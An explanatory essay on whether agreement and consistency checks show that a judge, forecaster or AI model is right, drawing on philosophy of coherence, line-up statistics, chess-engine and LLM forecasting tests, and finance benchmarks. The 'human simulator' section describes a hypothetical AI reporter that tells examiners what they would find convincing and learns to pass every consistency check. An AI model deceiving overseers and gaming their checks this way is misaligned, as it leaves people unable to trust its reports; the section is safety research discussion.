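Lewis's argument also depends on there being many possible wrong answers. When two witnesses who are each right 60% of the time name the same one of ten suspects, they are right 95% of the time, but with only two suspects the figure is 69%. A chatbot that has to choose between "at fault" and "not at fault" can give only one wrong answer, so two wrong answers always agree.

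### The impossibility results

If agreement helps, one would expect more coherence to help more. Two theorems show that this isn't true in general, even under favorable conditions.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, assume conditionally independent sources that are all equally, and only partly, reliable. They prove that these four principles can't all hold:

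- Probabilism: the coherence of a set of claims depends only on how probable the claims and their combinations were before anyone reported them.
- Holism: coherence belongs to whole sets of claims, not just to single claims measured against background beliefs.
- Ordering: for any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other, and the ranking is transitive.
- Separability: other things being equal, a more coherent set of reported claims is more likely to be true as a whole.

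They measure a source's reliability by r = 1 − q/p, where q is the chance that the source reports a claim if it is false and p is the chance that it reports the claim if it is true. At r = 0.9, a source is a tenth as likely to report a false claim as a true one. Their proof compares two sets of three claims.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior chance that no claim is false | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one is false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
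| Exactly two are false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three are false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| All true, given reports with r = 0.5 | 17% | 15% |
| All true, given reports with r = 0.9 | 61% | 65% |

Ranking Set 1 as more coherent fails at r = 0.9, where Set 2 is more likely to be true. Ranking Set 2 as more coherent fails at r = 0.5, where Set 1 is more likely to be true. A tie fails at both values, if equally coherent sets are supposed to be equally credible. The proof therefore doesn't need a definition of coherence. It holds fixed the reliability of the sources and the prior probability that the whole set is true, which is enough to avoid the contradiction when there are only two claims. Bovens and Hartmann suspect that Ordering is the principle to give up, because it may not always make sense to ask which of two sets is more coherent.

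Olsson proved that no measure of coherence is both informative and truth conducive, even for just two witnesses who say the same thing. The witnesses are conditionally independent and each has some credibility, but their reliability is uncertain, and their agreement can change the estimate of it. A measure is informative if its score for such pairs of reports can vary with the probabilities. It is truth conducive if, other things being equal, a higher score always goes with a higher probability that the story is true, given the reports. "Other things being equal" here means that the initial probability that a witness is reliable stays the same, while the prior probability of the story may vary.

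Agreement between two witnesses who name the same suspect can make their answer more likely to be true if each witness either knows who did it or picks a suspect at random.

| | Each witness has a 10% chance of knowing | Each witness has a 50% chance of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Two suspects | 60% likely to be guilty | 90% likely to be guilty |
| Ten suspects | 33% likely to be guilty | 93% likely to be guilty |

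Agreement on one of ten suspects is more striking, but each suspect has a lower prior probability of guilt. Which effect is larger depends on the witnesses. Whichever row a measure ranks as more coherent, the other row has the higher probability in one of the columns.

Neither theorem contradicts the calculation about Smith. If sources are conditionally independent and each has some credibility, their agreement does make the claim more likely to be true. But greater coherence does not imply greater probability. The theorems don't apply directly to flip rates, because coherence measures also depend on how probable the claims were beforehand, and flip rates don't. Still, the theorems make it hard to see how anyone could turn a consistency score into a probability of being right without separate information about reliability.

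### Replies to the theorems

Some philosophers accept the theorems and look for a weaker connection between coherence and truth. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, on almost all the established measures, a more coherent set of claims is usually also more probable. Gregory Wheeler questions the independence assumption and suggests asking whether coherence is a sign that the sources are reliable, rather than that their claims are true. Coherence does indicate reliability in some standard cases, but Stefan Schubert has proved that no measure of coherence does so in general.

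Others, including Wouter Meijs and Igor Douven, question what "other things being equal" should cover. Huemer, for instance, would also hold fixed the prior probability of each separate claim, and the impossibility proof then fails. Olsson, who is a party to the dispute he describes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, warns that if enough is held fixed, coherence becomes truth conducive by definition.

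Huemer also took back his own 1997 argument. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he explains that conditional independence was too strong a condition. It was meant to exclude a witness who copies another. A coherentist needs only that, once the first witness has asserted something, the second is more likely to agree if it is true than if it is false. In an extreme case, if A is true, the two witnesses are equally likely to both assert it or both stay silent. If A is false, exactly one asserts it, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each witness therefore asserts A half the time whether or not it is true, so neither has any credibility alone, but if both assert A, it is certain.

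Huemer points out that in all cases of this kind, two silent witnesses also count as evidence for A. To avoid this problem, he redefines a witness without credibility as one whose assertion doesn't change the probability of A when the other witness doesn't support it. This is consistent, but it concedes most of Lewis's point. If an unsupported assertion doesn't change the probability of A and a supported one raises it, then the first assertion must already raise it slightly before anyone asks the second witness. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible.

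*Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023) is a more recent defense of coherence. It judges measures of coherence by how well they pick out true sets of claims. Hartmann and Trpin's new measure does this better than its rivals, and they argue that coherence is probably the best guide available when more direct evidence is missing. In one of their examples, three studies report melting glaciers, rising seas and warming surface water, findings that are more plausible together than melting glaciers and falling seas would be. But they also assume that the reports come from independent and partially reliable sources, an assumption that fits a language model less well.

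### One model asked many times

Bovens and Hartmann note that sources acting in unison are indistinguishable from a single source. Huemer makes the same point about one witness who repeats a statement. An examiner who puts ten wordings of a dilemma to one model in ten separate conversations prevents it from copying its earlier answers, but all ten answers still come from the same network, with the same training data and biases.

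Suppose a model answers 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Each answer might have an independent 25% chance of being wrong. Or, out of every 100 questions, the model might get about 70 right and 20 wrong however the examiner words them, and answer the other 10 effectively at random.

| Wordings that all get the same answer | Right, if errors are independent | Right, if the model has fixed errors |
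|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 76% |
| 10 | 99.998% | 78% |

In the right-hand column, agreement between two wordings mostly just confirms that the question isn't one of the coin tosses. Conditional independence fails badly. The model gets an average question wrong 25% of the time, but after one wrong answer it gets the next wording of the same question wrong 90% of the time. However many rewordings agree, the chance that their answer is right never exceeds 78%, because the model is wrong on 20 of the roughly 90 questions it answers consistently.

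The size of the fixed share in real models has to be measured, and so does the extent to which different models make the same mistakes, as they may because they learn from much of the same text. The examiner has some influence over the fixed share and can reduce it by choosing variants on which the suspected mistake would produce a different answer. If a model favors whoever tells the story, retelling a quarrel from the other side should expose that. But a model that learned its ethics from the writings of a society that accepted slavery would probably approve of slavery in every paraphrase and from every point of view, so these variants wouldn't expose the mistake.

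### When agreement is too good

Under some conditions, further agreement makes an answer less likely to be true. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculate this effect for police line-ups. They use experimental figures in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and they estimate that witnesses pick out an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that every witness in a biased line-up has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. They assume that guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start.

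The probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses, falls to 59% with ten, and is almost back to 50% with more than twenty. It falls because honest witnesses often fail to recognize a guilty man. All ten would pick him in only about one in 700 fair line-ups, but in about a third of biased ones. Ten unanimous witnesses are therefore strong evidence that the line-up is biased, and a biased line-up gives the police no information about whether the suspect is guilty. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

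Real witnesses have agreed in large numbers and still been wrong. Victoria University of Wellington's *PhD helps us understand juror decision making and wrongful convictions* (2021) recounts the case of Adolf Beck, whom 22 women picked out of line-ups in London around the turn of the twentieth century. The judge called the evidence of identity "absolutely overwhelming", and Beck went to prison for frauds he hadn't committed.

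The exact numbers are less trustworthy than the mechanism. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a reply also titled *Too good to be true*, objects that Gunn and colleagues have no data on how often real line-ups are biased in this way, and that the result depends heavily on treating witnesses as independent. The model Gunn and colleagues use also assumes that a biased line-up gives no information about guilt. They note that if it gave a little, the probability of guilt would fall and then rise back toward certainty as more witnesses agreed.

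Unanimity is also no cause for suspicion when good witnesses would all agree anyway. In *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016), Derek Abbott, one of the researchers, gives the example of witnesses whom the suspect had held hostage for a month, who should all recognize him. Similarly, a language model that almost never varies its verdicts can be expected to give fifty identical answers, whether they are right or wrong. But if a model normally departs from its usual verdict 10% of the time on hard dilemmas, the probability of fifty identical answers is only about 0.5%, and the examiner has reason to wonder whether some word in the question is triggering a stock reply.

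Gunn and colleagues give another example that is closer to a consistency check. Cryptographers use a test for prime numbers that wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time. In theory, 64 rounds reduce the risk to 4⁻⁶⁴, or 2⁻¹²⁸. But a memory error, caused for instance by a cosmic ray, can change a single bit of the program and make it accept every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for a machine that has run for a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the theoretical risk. Further rounds can't reduce it, because they all run on the same damaged program.

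### The human simulator

Cosmic rays cause errors at random. For AI systems with better judgment than their examiners, the more worrying fault is one that training rewards. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, explains this fault using the example of an AI that guards a diamond.

The AI predicts what a security camera will show after various sequences of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. A thief might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after the theft. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the tampering will happen. The researchers therefore want to train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, but they can train it only on cases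 where people are sure of the answer.

Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator takes what the AI has inferred about the room and expresses it in terms people understand. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, which is when people need the reporter. If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, training favors the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

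Christiano and colleagues consider consistency checks as a remedy. Suppose two situations are nearly identical, but the tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other. A human simulator would report it only in the first, and an examiner who compared the two might notice. But once training penalizes such inconsistencies, a bad reporter can learn to give whatever answers would satisfy every check that people know how to apply. Christiano and colleagues call this the "look consistent game". They suspect that some way to cheat always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. Cheating might even be easier than honesty, because it mostly requires a model of the examiners, who don't get more complicated as the AI does.

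The rival to "this system reports what it knows" is now "this system reports what we would find convincing". Both hypotheses predict a pass, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, however many checks there are. It could even be below 1. Suppose an honest system passes each check 95% of the time, because correct answers sometimes fail soft checks, while a simulator passes 99.9% of the time. If the checks are independent, someone who was 90% sure the system was honest should be only 77% sure after twenty passes in a row. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the same as in the line-ups. The problem may be worse for moral questions than for diamonds, because the same people's sense of what is convincing can shape both the training and the checks.

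Christiano and colleagues don't claim that any existing system works like this. They look for any possible case in which a training strategy would fail, however unlikely. They call their argument about consistency checks "very far from watertight". If examiners pick their sets of questions at random, a bad reporter has to give consistent answers across an enormous number of situations it can't foresee. With some checks, that may take so much more computation than telling the truth that training would settle on the honest reporter.

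## Chess engines, forecasters and legal judgments put to the test

Chess engines judge positions far better than people do, which makes them a natural first test of the method. Fluri and colleagues ran their largest experiment on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that explores possible continuations of a game and rates the position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win), with 0 meaning a draw. They let Leela search 400 points in its tree of continuations for each position, enough for superhuman play, and removed nearly all randomness, so chance can't explain the differences they found.

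| Check | What the examiner does | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | Rotates or reflects a board without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | Plays the move that Leela rates best | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | Plays the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | Gives White's setup to Black and Black's to White | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

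In the two checks that involve a move, the turn passes to the opponent, so Leela's rating should change sign but keep its size. The 400,000 positions came from the middle of master-level games. The check that rotates or reflects the board needs positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 boards at random, with four matching pieces on each side. They tried seven rotations or reflections of each board and recorded the largest difference in rating, which gave Leela more chances to fail than the other checks did.

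Most of the differences are small, and the recommended-move check allows for some difference. A game becomes less uncertain as it goes on, so a rating can legitimately shift by roughly 1/N when N half-moves remain. The large differences are errors. About 180 of the transformed boards got ratings more than 0.5 away from those of their equivalent boards, so at least one rating in each pair was more than 0.25 from the right value. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

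Leela can be excellent at evaluating chess positions overall and still make some bad errors.

### More search, and a harder search

Leela became more consistent with eight times as much search. The share of recommended moves that changed the rating by more than 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%, and the share that changed it by more than 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%. Failures became 3 to 6.6 times rarer, depending on the threshold, which is a smaller change than the eightfold increase in search.

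Stronger play and greater consistency don't always go together, though. Stockfish, another superhuman engine, can rate positions with a neural network or with an older formula designed by human experts. Fluri and colleagues adjusted the amount of search until each version scored about even against Leela. The older formula needed about 4.1 million search points, while the network needed 81,000. At equal strength, the version with the older formula had fewer large failures on all four checks. With only 81,000 points, it played much worse than the network version and lost its advantage in consistency. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that the extra search, rather than the quality of the formula, had made it more consistent.

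The researchers then used a genetic algorithm to search for failures deliberately. It started with 1,000 random boards and kept those whose ratings changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It then swapped pieces between the boards it kept, made small random changes and repeated the process. On a stronger setting of Leela, random search had found differences above 0.75 on 0.01% of 50,000 boards, or about five. Three runs of the genetic algorithm, with the same number of boards, found them on 0.08% to 0.2%. The runs found fewer differences above 0.05 than random search did, about 9% against 15%, so the algorithm found larger errors rather than more errors overall.

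A failure rate depends on how the examiner chose the questions. A system may pass 50,000 random checks and still have many weak points that someone could find by searching for them. The failure rate from such a search is also a poor guide to how often an ordinary user will run into an error.

### Forecasts and legal decisions by early language models

Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models in early 2023. They asked 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants and counted "strong" violations of the consistency rules, using a separate measure for each rule.

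| Check | Sets of questions | What counts as a strong violation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | The two probabilities miss a total of 100% by more than 20 points | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | The highest and lowest of four answers differ by more than 20 points | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | Forecasts for five dates have a rank correlation below 0.6 with the correct order | 42.0% | 16.0% |
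| Bayes' rule | 51 | The two ways of calculating a joint probability differ by more than 0.04 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The monotonicity check used quantities that can only move one way, such as the men's 100-meter record, which can't get slower between 2025 and 2040. The Bayes' rule check used sets of questions like the one about a party winning the presidency and the popular vote, where the two calculations gave 0.45 and 0.36.

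GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on the first three checks but only a little better on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks may therefore keep finding errors as models improve. They may be right, but the Bayes' rule check in the last row also has a stricter threshold. Its measure takes the square root of the difference, so a mismatch of only 4 points counts as strong. This makes it unfair to compare results on Bayes' rule with results on the other checks, though the comparison between the two models is still fair.

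Randomness explains little of this inconsistency. The control with repeated questions showed this for GPT-3.5-turbo, and each answer was already the median of three or more runs. But many of that model's worst negation failures occurred because it missed the word "not", or because it produced the right forecast and then gave the probability of the opposite event. Such failures prove that an answer was wrong, but they are evidence more of how the model processed the question than of its underlying forecast.

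The bail experiment used the records of 1,560 real suspects. Fluri and colleagues gave each suspect ten fictional counterparts, five with a worse record and five with a better one, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. The model could answer yes, no or undecided. Its answer moved in the wrong direction in 78 cases, or 5%. Only ten of these were outright reversals. In three, a worse record turned a refusal into bail, and in seven, a better record turned bail into a refusal. The other 68 involved an answer of "undecided".

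Fluri and colleagues think the rate was low because each record contained only a few facts, which made it easy for the model to follow a simple rule. A simple rule, such as refusing bail to everyone, can pass this check every time and still be bad law.

Their other legal test used a small language model trained to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. It was right on 81.6% of test cases. When they reworded one fact chosen at random, the prediction rarely changed, and then only if the model had already been close to 50%. As with the chess boards, a targeted search found more failures. When they used the model's internals to find the fact it weighted most heavily and reworded that one, half of the "no violation" predictions flipped, compared with 7% of the "violation" predictions.

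### Putting a price on inconsistency

Paleka and colleagues, who tested the leading models of 2024, express every violation as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Using the same measure for every rule makes it possible to tell whether a model is worse at negation or at conditional probabilities.

A bookmaker who never changed prices would lose unlimited sums to such a trader. Paleka and colleagues instead imagine a market maker whose prices move with each trade. If the trader moves the price of an event from F to p, the trader's profit is:

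- ln(p/F) if the event happens
- ln((1 − p)/(1 − F)) if it doesn't

Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to a question and 40% to a paraphrase of it. The trader doesn't know the answer but knows that both questions must have the same one, so the trader moves both prices to a common p. A high p pays best if the event happens and a low p pays best if it doesn't. The guaranteed profit is largest where the two outcomes pay the same, which is at p = 0.555:

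- The event happens: ln(0.555/0.70) + ln(0.555/0.40) = ln 1.10 ≈ 0.095
- The event doesn't happen: ln(0.445/0.30) + ln(0.445/0.60) = ln 1.10 ≈ 0.095

The violation is therefore 0.095. Paleka and colleagues count any violation of 0.01 or more as a failure. For the other rules, the trader considers every logically possible combination of outcomes and looks, usually by computer, for the prices that give the largest profit in the worst case.

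The logarithm makes the measure stricter near 0% and 100%. Suppose one forecaster gives 50% and 60% to an event and its negation, and another gives 89% and 1%. Both totals are ten points from 100%, but the violation is 0.010 for the first forecaster and 0.057 for the second. The higher score is reasonable because the second forecaster has in effect given the negation both 11% and 1%, which are very different estimates of a risk.

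Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes a variant with fixed prices and a limit on the total stake. If a forecaster gives 60% to both an event and its negation, the guaranteed profit is 10 cents per dollar of tickets. The variant covers any collection of related forecasts at once. If the profit is zero, no further test of the same answers could find them incoherent, though Andrews stresses that the underlying beliefs could still be terrible.

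### Consistent forecasters and accurate ones

Paleka and colleagues also provide the best evidence that consistency is a sign of accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Paleka and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as forecasters. Some reasoned before answering, while others gave only a number. The test used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All had known answers by late August 2024, after the models' training data ended. From these questions, the researchers built 500 sets of linked questions for each of their ten rules. For each rule, they calculated the correlation between the forecasters' average violations and their Brier scores.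 A correlation near 1 means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate, while a correlation near 0 means that consistency did not indicate accuracy.

| Rule | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional (the same rule with three events) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
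| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B) + F(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| F(A or B) lies between the larger of F(A) and F(B) and their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

An examiner who knew none of the outcomes could have ranked these forecasters almost in order of accuracy using only violations of the rule in the top row. The conditional rule and its chained version predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. Conditional probabilities can't be the whole reason, since the expected-evidence rule also uses them and did badly on both sets. Negation and paraphrase, the checks easiest to apply to moral questions, did fairly well on one set and failed on the other.

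Only 14 forecasters were tested on the first set of questions and 12 on the second. By the standard approximation, a correlation of 0.92 among 14 independent forecasters is compatible with a true value between about 0.76 and 0.97. For the overall correlation of 0.49 among 12, the range is about −0.12 to 0.83, which includes zero. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the forecasters weren't independent. GPT-4o, for instance, appears three times in slightly different forms. Paleka and colleagues also tried ten rules on two sets of questions with two measures of violation, which gave 40 correlations. The 0.92 is the highest of these, and the highest of many noisy results is usually an overestimate.

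The researchers left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25. Including models that were bad at everything would have made the correlations look stronger.

General ability could also produce the pattern. A more capable model makes fewer slips in arithmetic and logic and knows more about the world, so its consistency and accuracy would rise together even if there were no further link between them. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the consistency checks with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The models' error rates on MMLU's college-level questions had a correlation with their Brier scores of 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The correlations for the ten consistency checks were slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49. They were higher still, at 0.85 and 0.66, with the other measure of violation, which tests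 whether a mismatch is larger than sampling error would explain.

Consistency may contain some information about forecasting that an exam score lacks, but with a dozen forecasters, the difference is too small to be sure of. Nobody has reported how strong the correlation is among models of equal ability. Training dates also complicate the comparison, because a model with more recent data can get a better Brier score without being a better forecaster.

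Training experiments suggest that knowledge leads to consistency more readily than the reverse. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which a model trained only on the outcomes of its forecasts also became more consistent on Paleka's checks. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to remove the trader's profit, they saw no reliable gain in accuracy.

At best, a correlation between consistency and accuracy across forecasters helps someone choose a forecaster, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular consistent forecast is right. The correlation also comes from questions that took months to settle, and might not hold for questions that take decades. Paleka and colleagues have built 3,000 checks from questions that resolve by 2028, which will eventually show whether it holds over a few years.

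### Pooling human judgments

Psychologists have long asked whether coherent people are more accurate. Early studies found no consistent relationship. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) attribute this to small samples and mismatched measures, since opposite errors canceled out in the coherence scores but not in the accuracy scores. Later studies found a link. For example, "superforecasters", who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, were more coherent than other participants.

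Researchers have used this link to improve group forecasts. They ask each person for several related probabilities, find the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability, and give each person's forecasts less weight the further their answers were from that set.

Suppose someone says there is an 80% chance that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, a 30% chance that Buzz Aldrin was, and a 90% chance that it was one of the two. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 20 points too high. The nearest coherent answers are about 73%, 23% and 97%, at a distance of 0.115 from the originals. Under one of the weighting formulas that Collins and colleagues tested, e^(−10 × distance), this person's answers would get about a third as much weight as perfectly coherent ones.

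Karvetski and colleagues (2013) report in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* that adjusting and weighting answers in this way improved on a simple average by up to 30%. Their data included 58 students' answers to the moon question and 59 others like it. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang and colleagues (2011) used nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from some 16,000 people. Weighting people by two measures of likely credibility made the pooled forecasts more accurate than adjusting for coherence alone.

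Collins and colleagues reanalyzed the students' answers to isolate the effect of weighting, which cut the average error by 21.4% in the best case. Weighting worked better when at least 60 other questions separated the related ones than when they came one after another. People who knew who first walked on the moon gave coherent answers either way, while people who were guessing could make their numbers add up when they saw the questions together, but not when they had forgotten their earlier answers. Coherence is therefore most informative when it is hard to achieve without knowing the answer.

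Spacing the questions doesn't expose every unreliable judge. Someone who answers 50% to both a statement and its negation will be coherent without remembering their earlier answer, and so will someone who is certain of a falsehood. A student who was sure that Aldrin went first would give him 100% and Armstrong 0% every time, and a method that favored coherent judges would give this student full weight.

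Coherence on other topics was also a poor guide. When Collins and colleagues weighted each person's answer to a question by that person's coherence on the other 59, the improvement was small when the questions were spaced and almost nothing when they were grouped. Coherence was a much better sign of who knew the answer to a given question than of who was a good judge in general. This is discouraging for an examiner who hopes to certify a model on checkable questions and then trust it on uncheckable ones, though people and models may differ here.

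Collins and colleagues distinguish the moon question, where coherent reasoning can't supply the missing fact, from tasks in which accuracy depends mostly on coherence. In experiments with 2,858 people, participants received statistics about two species of turtle and estimated the missing ones. The missing figures followed from the given ones by Bayes' theorem, so anyone who reasoned coherently would get them right.

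### An index of expertise

The researchers who developed these weights had answer keys with which to show that they worked. In 2003, the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a score for fields that may never have one, such as grading essays or sentencing offenders. It is called the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index, and *Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009) explains that the third name honors the statistician William Cochran, who had independently proposed a similar ratio for comparing ways of recording responses. The index rests on two properties that any expert should have, responding differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones:

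index = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Suppose three instructors each grade the same three essays twice, without recognizing them the second time. A simple version of the index for each instructor is the variance of their average grades for the three essays divided by the variance between their repeated grades for the same essay.

| Instructor | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
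| Ann | 60, 62 | 70, 72 | 80, 82 | 100 ÷ 2 = 50 |
| Ben | 70, 72 | 70, 72 | 70, 72 | 0 ÷ 2 = 0 |
| Cara | 80, 78 | 70, 68 | 60, 58 | 100 ÷ 2 = 50 |

All three are equally consistent, so a repeat test alone wouldn't distinguish them. The index identifies Ben, who gives every essay the same grades, like the forecaster who always says 50%. This makes it better than a simple consistency check, and it would be easy to apply to a language model that gives every dilemma the same cautious verdict.

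Ann and Cara have the same index, although they rank the essays in opposite orders. If Ann is right about all three, Cara is as wrong as she can be. Reversing a set of grades leaves every variance unchanged, so the index is the same for an expert and for someone who reliably gets everything backward. Distinguishing them requires an answer key to measure validity, the degree to which a judgment is right.

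### Forecasters of 2025 and 2026

Forecasting systems have improved greatly since the early tests. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) describe current systems as competitive with expert human forecasters, but show that better forecasting hasn't automatically made them consistent. They gave GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, access to news search and asked it 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, along with related questions that another model had written. They reviewed 150 of the sets of related questions by hand and found no faulty ones.

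GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its negation should add up to 100%, but the total had a root-mean-square error of 22 points, a measure that gives extra weight to large errors. When Yuan and colleagues asked about three or more events of which exactly one had to happen, the total was off by 47 points on the same measure. The model did much better on nested events, such as winning an election by at least 1% and by at least 5%, where the average violation was about 2 points per step.

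*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports better results. On its benchmark, Prophet Arena, most models did extremely well on checks of mutually exclusive and nested outcomes. The difference is probably due to how the questions were presented. Prophet Arena checks the probabilities for several outcomes listed under one event, and a model that sees the list can make its numbers fit together. Yuan and colleagues asked each question separately. If this explains the difference, the high scores on Prophet Arena are less informative than Yuan and colleagues' results.

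Even under the harder conditions, inconsistency made up only a small part of GPT-5.1's error. For a forecast and its negation, the inconsistent part of the squared penalty is d²/2, where d is how far their sum is from 1. The average d² was 0.047, so inconsistency contributed about 0.023 per pair. The model's Brier score was 0.152, so if its negated forecasts were about as accurate as the originals, the whole penalty was about 0.30 per pair. The negation check could therefore detect about 8% of the error, and the other 92% would have remained even if every pair had added up to 1.

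## How often consistent answers are wrong where the truth is known

Even if more consistent models were always more accurate, a model's consistent answers might be no more reliable than its inconsistent ones. Suppose three models are right on 60%, 75% and 90% of questions and give consistent answers to 70%, 80% and 90% of them. An examiner without an answer key could use consistency to rank the models by accuracy. But if each model is as likely to be consistent when it is wrong as when it is right, 40% of the first model's consistent answers are wrong, the same share as among its inconsistent answers.

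The correlation between consistency and accuracy can also be negative. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models the questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases. The correlation was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters and −0.51 among smaller models. Six of the weakest models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, about 24% on average, as one would expect if each picked the same option number nearly every time. A model that did this would rarely change its answer when a question was paraphrased, but would be right on only about a quarter of four-option questions.

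To find out how likely an answer is to be right if it passes a consistency check, someone has to run the check on questions with an answer key and count how many right and wrong answers pass.

### A count with an answer key

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, counted how often consistent answers were wrong in finance. They tested OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four sets. Three sets were multiple choice, two from different levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam and one from the Chartered Market Technician (CMT) exam. The fourth, FinQA, requires calculations from financial tables.

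Other models altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, and produced three variants of each kind. Zhang and colleagues scored how well the answers to the original and its three variants agreed, from 0 to 1, and counted 0.8 or more as consistent.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent (pass) | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
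| Inconsistent (failure) | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

Right answers passed 92.5% of the time and wrong answers 60.2%, so a pass was about 1.5 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one (a likelihood ratio of 0.925 ÷ 0.602). A pass lowers the chance of error from 8.7% to 5.8%. Wrong answers failed 39.8% of the time and right answers 7.5%, so a failure was about 5.3 times as likely for a wrong answer and raises the chance of error to 33.7%.

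Two-thirds of the main answers that failed the check were right, and the error in those cases was presumably in one of the variants. The check is still useful for deciding what to review first, because the 10% of answers that failed contained 40% of the errors. But reviewing only those answers would miss the other 60% of errors.

The 23,170 observations come from only 800 questions. Each question appears again for every kind of variation and for several combinations of models that wrote and checked the variants, so repeated mistakes on a single question can count dozens of times. This makes the percentages less precise than they would be with 23,170 separate questions.

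They also vary between question sets. The likelihood ratio of a pass is at most 1 divided by the share of wrong answers that pass, and it reaches that maximum only if every right answer passes.

| Question set | Errors | Errors that passed | Share that passed | Highest possible ratio for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 515 | 248 | 48% | 2.1 |
| CFA Level 2 | 542 | 317 | 58% | 1.7 |
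| CMT | 630 | 377 | 60% | 1.7 |
| FinQA | 327 | 271 | 83% | 1.2 |

The models got roughly 8% to 9% of answers wrong in all four sets, so one could not have predicted from their accuracy that passing the consistency check would be much weaker evidence of a correct answer on FinQA.

### Identical answers and negated questions

In 942 of the 1,213 consistent errors (77.7%), the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of a fixed preference for the wrong answer, which more sampling wouldn't remove. They are probably right, but the percentage mostly reflects the question format. Under their formula, four answers score 1 if they all agree and about 0.59 if one differs, so a multiple-choice question reaches the 0.8 cutoff only when all four agree. The three multiple-choice sets contributed 248 + 317 + 377 = 942 consistent errors, the same as the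 number with identical answers. The remaining 271 match the FinQA total.

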